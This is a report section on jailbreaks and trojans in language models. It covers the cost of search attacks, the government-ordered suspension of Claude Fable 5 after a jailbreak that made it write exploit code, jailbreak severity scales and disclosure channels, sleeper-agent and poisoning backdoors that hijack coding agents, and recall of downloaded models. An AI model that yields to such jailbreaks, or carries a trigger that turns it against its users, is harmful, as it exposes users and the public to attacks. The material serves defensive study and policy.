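A defence that can be broken can still be useful if it makes attacks take more effort than they are worth. Nasr and colleagues tested whether defences could be broken, not how much effort it would take, and they allowed the attacker plenty of computing power. They rightly argue that a defence that can be broken with a day of computing on ordinary hardware lacks the kind of security that cryptography provides, but such a defence might still deter a casual attacker.

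Researchers have needed far more queries to break some defences than others, a difference that a success rate alone does not show. In the tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, successful searches typically took between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. UK AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers took 660,000. If a company banned each account after 100 suspicious queries, a typical search in those tests would need one or two accounts, while the attack on the classifiers would need 6,600. The comparison is rough because the attacks had different goals.

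Results may also differ because some developers invest more in defences than others. On FAR.AI's leaderboard, the same set of attacks easily broke some companies' models but produced no universal jailbreak for others. GPT-5 Mini with no added defence resisted the search attack better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with six of the seven defences in the table. OpenAI's own training is a likely reason, though the experiment did not test this. The failure of a small research project's defence is therefore weak evidence of what a company could achieve with years of work. Still, by the time of its trends report, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, so investment had made attacks harder without preventing them.

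Making attacks difficult protects a system less well when an attacker has to do the work only once, as with a universal jailbreak that somebody then publishes. With an open-weight model, an attacker can search for as long as necessary without risking a ban. For a trojan, nearly all the work comes before release. Once the contractor has added the poisoned examples to the publisher's training data, one mention of marmalade is enough to get a spoiler.

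## What happens when a jailbreak or trojan reaches a deployed system?

People regularly find jailbreaks in released assistants, and companies, governments and researchers disagree about how to respond. The most prominent dispute over a jailbreak concerns Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic withdrew under a US government order three days after releasing it. Researchers have planted many trojans in experiments, but there is almost no public record of attackers using one.

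### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had the filters and wide safety margin described earlier. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government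 directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, describes running a script that sent Fable 5 a message about once a minute. The model stopped answering at 9:59 p.m.

The order cited national security but, by Anthropic's account, gave no details. According to *Suspending Fable 5 access*, an administration official told the news site Axios that the Commerce Department acted because another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. The official was probably referring to the Amazon finding, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model.

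Anthropic called the finding a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and argued that it gave attackers nothing new. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. The company also objected that if governments recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no leading developer could release anything. UK AISI's record of finding universal jailbreaks, a more serious weakness, supports this objection.

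But Anthropic's comparison doesn't show how dangerous the technique was. Weaker models could find the flaws in Amazon's report, so those flaws were not a hard test of Fable 5. An attacker would have gained something new if the technique had also worked on flaws that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Fable 5, but the tests it describes cover only the flaws in the report.

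Two days after the suspension, the law firm Mishcon de Reya criticised both sides in *Who pulls the plug* (2026). It pointed out that Anthropic had promoted the model as exceptionally powerful and dangerous, then defended it by saying other models could do the same things. These claims are easier to reconcile than the firm suggests, because a jailbreak may unlock only a small part of what a model can do. The firm also questioned whether the government was acting as a neutral regulator. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. A federal judge found that the government's measures appeared designed to punish Anthropic. The June order didn't necessarily have the same motive, but it gave no detailed reasons, so outsiders had little basis for judging.

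*Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the order as the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model. It mainly objects that companies could not have known what standard they had to meet. The article discloses that DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board.

On 26 June, the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a classifier to block the Amazon technique. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If that is accurate, the department's own experts thought highly of the old safeguards, which its order had treated as inadequate.

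As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to notify it promptly of significant jailbreaks.

### Scoring a jailbreak's severity

The dispute was partly about how serious the jailbreak was, and the industry had no agreed way to measure that. In July, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If each level were four times as serious, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a CJS-1.

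Suppose a jailbreak gets a coding assistant to find severe flaws in banking software that experts would struggle to find themselves. It works on several kinds of flaw, but only after dozens of carefully worded attempts. The researcher who found it spent months on the work and has told only the developer. The draft would score it on four measures:

| Measure | What it covers | Score for this jailbreak |
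|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | 4, the maximum, because it greatly speeds up experts and misuse could be severe |
| Breadth | How many targets and types of attack it works on | Above 0, because it works on more than a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Low, because it needs skilled prompting and many retries |
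| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could learn the technique | 0, because it took months to find and remains confidential |

The four scores add up to a provisional level. Assessors can raise that level, for example if nobody can fix the weakness soon, but they can't lower it.

If the researcher posts the technique online, discoverability rises from 0 to the maximum, even though the model has not changed. If ordinary scanning tools can later find the same flaws, capability gain drops to 0, scoring stops, and the jailbreak becomes CJS-0, no matter how broad or easy it is. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. Before any other tool could find the flaw, a jailbreak that found it would have been serious, but one that finds it today would score zero.

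By this standard, the Amazon jailbreak would be CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything it unlocked. Anthropic therefore helped write a scale that supports its own side of the dispute. It makes sense to ask what a jailbreak adds to existing tools, but the answer depends on which tools the assessor chooses for comparison. If several companies' models had the same weakness, each company could cite the others' models and rate its own jailbreak CJS-0, even though attackers could still exploit all of the models.

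Adding the scores also combines how much harm a jailbreak could do with how likely attackers are to use it. A dangerous but obscure technique could get the same total as a famous one that helps attackers only a little. For ordinary software flaws, security teams can use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate severity and a separate system, EPSS, to estimate the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that people who score jailbreaks can learn from both.

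In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a rating system similar to CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Those criteria closely resemble Anthropic's. A shared scale would make it harder for each company to define a serious jailbreak in its own way, but someone would still have to decide who does the scoring.

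### Reporting a jailbreak

A developer can fix a jailbreak only after learning about it, but outsiders who find one often have nowhere to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe this problem from experience in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety training programme, and Gleave runs FAR.AI. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

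OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with specific channels for reporting jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. To report jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction, researchers must be accepted into a programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement bars them from revealing even fixed jailbreaks without permission. It is unclear whether researchers may tell other companies when a jailbreak also works on those companies' models. The developer grades each submission by its own unpublished criteria, even though admitting to a serious jailbreak would hurt its reputation.

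After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a less restrictive channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks. Anyone can submit one without signing an agreement, warn other affected companies, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for these submissions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic treats cybersecurity differently because of government pressure, not because biological or chemical jailbreaks are less serious.

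Google rejects disclosure programmes for jailbreaks, arguing that fixes need long-term work across several disciplines. The Fable 5 case suggests that this is only partly true, since Anthropic blocked the Amazon technique in less than three weeks. But blocking one technique doesn't remove the weakness that let it work.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes immediately:

- Limit non-disclosure agreements so that they protect prompts and harmful outputs, but allow researchers to describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period. Researchers should also be free to warn governments and other affected companies.
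- Publish the criteria for a serious jailbreak and, ideally, let researchers appeal to an independent expert.
- Accept reports all year and for many kinds of harm, not just during short contests.
- Share jailbreak data and fixes with other developers.

For the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house that would receive reports, grade them, alert every affected company at once and keep the details secret while the companies work on fixes. It would also pay researchers and publish statistics on how long fixes take. The CERT Coordination Center has played a similar role for ordinary software since 1988, though its job is easier because a software flaw usually has a definite fix. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into that centre's process, but it will help only if developers respond to the reports.

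Without a safe channel for reporting a jailbreak, a frustrated researcher might publish it before anyone can fix it. Anthropic has also warned that researchers might sell a jailbreak on a black market if they have no well-paid, legitimate way to report it.

### Trojans outside the laboratory

Attackers have already used jailbreaks in the real world. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attack plans, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks too. There appears to be no well-documented case of an attacker using a trojan in a language model's parameters against people who relied on the model.

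Most of the public evidence about trojans comes from researchers' experiments and warnings. Microsoft published two such accounts in one week of November 2026. Its *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) announced Lazarus, the neuron-editing method described earlier. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) likewise presents Lazarus as a demonstration. A Korean news report, *MS, 휴면 뉴런 10개 미만 조작해 AI를 잠복 에이전트로…클로드 코드가 대부분 찾았다* (송, 2026), adds that nobody had observed a real attack using the method. This is weak reassurance because the report appeared only two days after Microsoft's announcement.

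The other account concerns coding agents, assistants that write and run software. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) explain how attackers could hijack these agents by poisoning datasets or checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters). The hijacked agent could then run the attacker's commands on a user's computer. A company could be exposed by fine-tuning a public model or using a public dataset, without making any obvious mistake. The experiments by Hu and colleagues and by Boisvert and colleagues show that such attacks can work. Boisvert and colleagues also demonstrated a less obvious attack, which tampers with the environment where an agent collects its training examples.

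Security reports about "backdoors" in AI tools often describe ordinary malware instead. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analyses a code editor add-on that used the name of Anthropic's coding assistant. The add-on gave attackers lasting remote access to the victim's computer, but nobody had tampered with Claude. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes the Miasma worm, which spread in June 2026. The worm infected 32 software packages published under a Red Hat name, then attacked Microsoft's code repositories. AI coding tools ran the malicious code, but the attackers had put it in the files the tools handled, not in the models.

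These incidents show that attackers already target the software around assistants. Planting a trojan in a model might be a natural next step. But ordinary malware works well and is easier to make, which could be one reason no trojan attacks have become publicly known.

Another possible reason is that nobody has noticed them. Banerjee, writing for the compute policy team at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, makes this point about sabotage in general. Victims don't like to admit that someone has compromised their systems, and successful attackers have no reason to advertise. If investigators have a probability d of discovering each trojan in use, and there are N of them, the chance that they discover none is

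(1 − d)ᴺ

With d = 0.5, the chance of discovering none falls to about 6 percent with only four trojans in use. With d = 0.05, it takes 55 trojans to bring the chance that low. Nobody knows the value of d, but it could be small because current detection methods are limited. The lack of known cases is therefore some evidence that trojan attacks are not widespread, but dozens of trojans could still be undiscovered.

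Hugging Face hosts thousands of "abliterated" models, whose publishers advertise that they removed the refusal direction. That change doesn't make the models trojans, but anyone who downloads one is trusting a stranger not to have changed anything else.

### Patching and recall

What a developer can do about either failure depends mainly on who runs the model.

| | Model that the developer hosts | Model that users have downloaded |
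|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Add a filter, ban accounts, retrain the model or withdraw it | Publish a safer version, which users can ignore |
| Trojan | Block the trigger or payload if known, return to a clean version or withdraw the model | Warn users, who must replace or repair their own copies |

A company can act quickly on a model it hosts. Anthropic, for example, withdrew Fable 5 within hours and brought it back with a new filter within three weeks. But this also means that customers can quickly lose a model they depend on. Mishcon de Reya advises businesses to arrange alternatives in case a government order or legal dispute suddenly cuts off their access.

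A trojan in a hosted model can take longer to fix, even after the developer finds it. If the publisher discovered that "marmalade" makes its assistant reveal endings, it could block messages containing the word the same day. That would be only a temporary fix, because variations on a trigger sometimes work and the contractor might have planted more than one. The publisher would want to delete the 250 poisoned conversations and repeat that stage of training from an earlier checkpoint. If the poison had been in the pretraining data, there might be no clean checkpoint. The developer would then have to repeat pretraining, which can take months, or rely on removal methods that sometimes leave a trojan intact.

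Nobody can recall a downloaded model. Suppose 10,000 organisations download a model that turns out to have a trojan, and 90 percent of them replace it after a public warning. The other 1,000 are still exposed. Some users will also have fine-tuned the model and published the result under a new name, so people using those versions may not realise that the warning applies to them.

Because releasing a model's weights is irreversible, a developer has to do more of its testing beforehand. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned them to be as capable as possible at biology and cybersecurity tasks, to estimate what malicious users could do by removing the models' safeguards. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the altered models did worse than o3, whose biological risk OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" threshold.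 This kind of test does not protect users from a trojan that someone else adds to a copy of the model.

Downloading a model has some security advantages. Users can examine its parameters for signs of tampering, and no company or government can switch off their copy overnight. But users also take over work a hosting company would otherwise do, including following security warnings, adding filters and deciding when to stop using the model.
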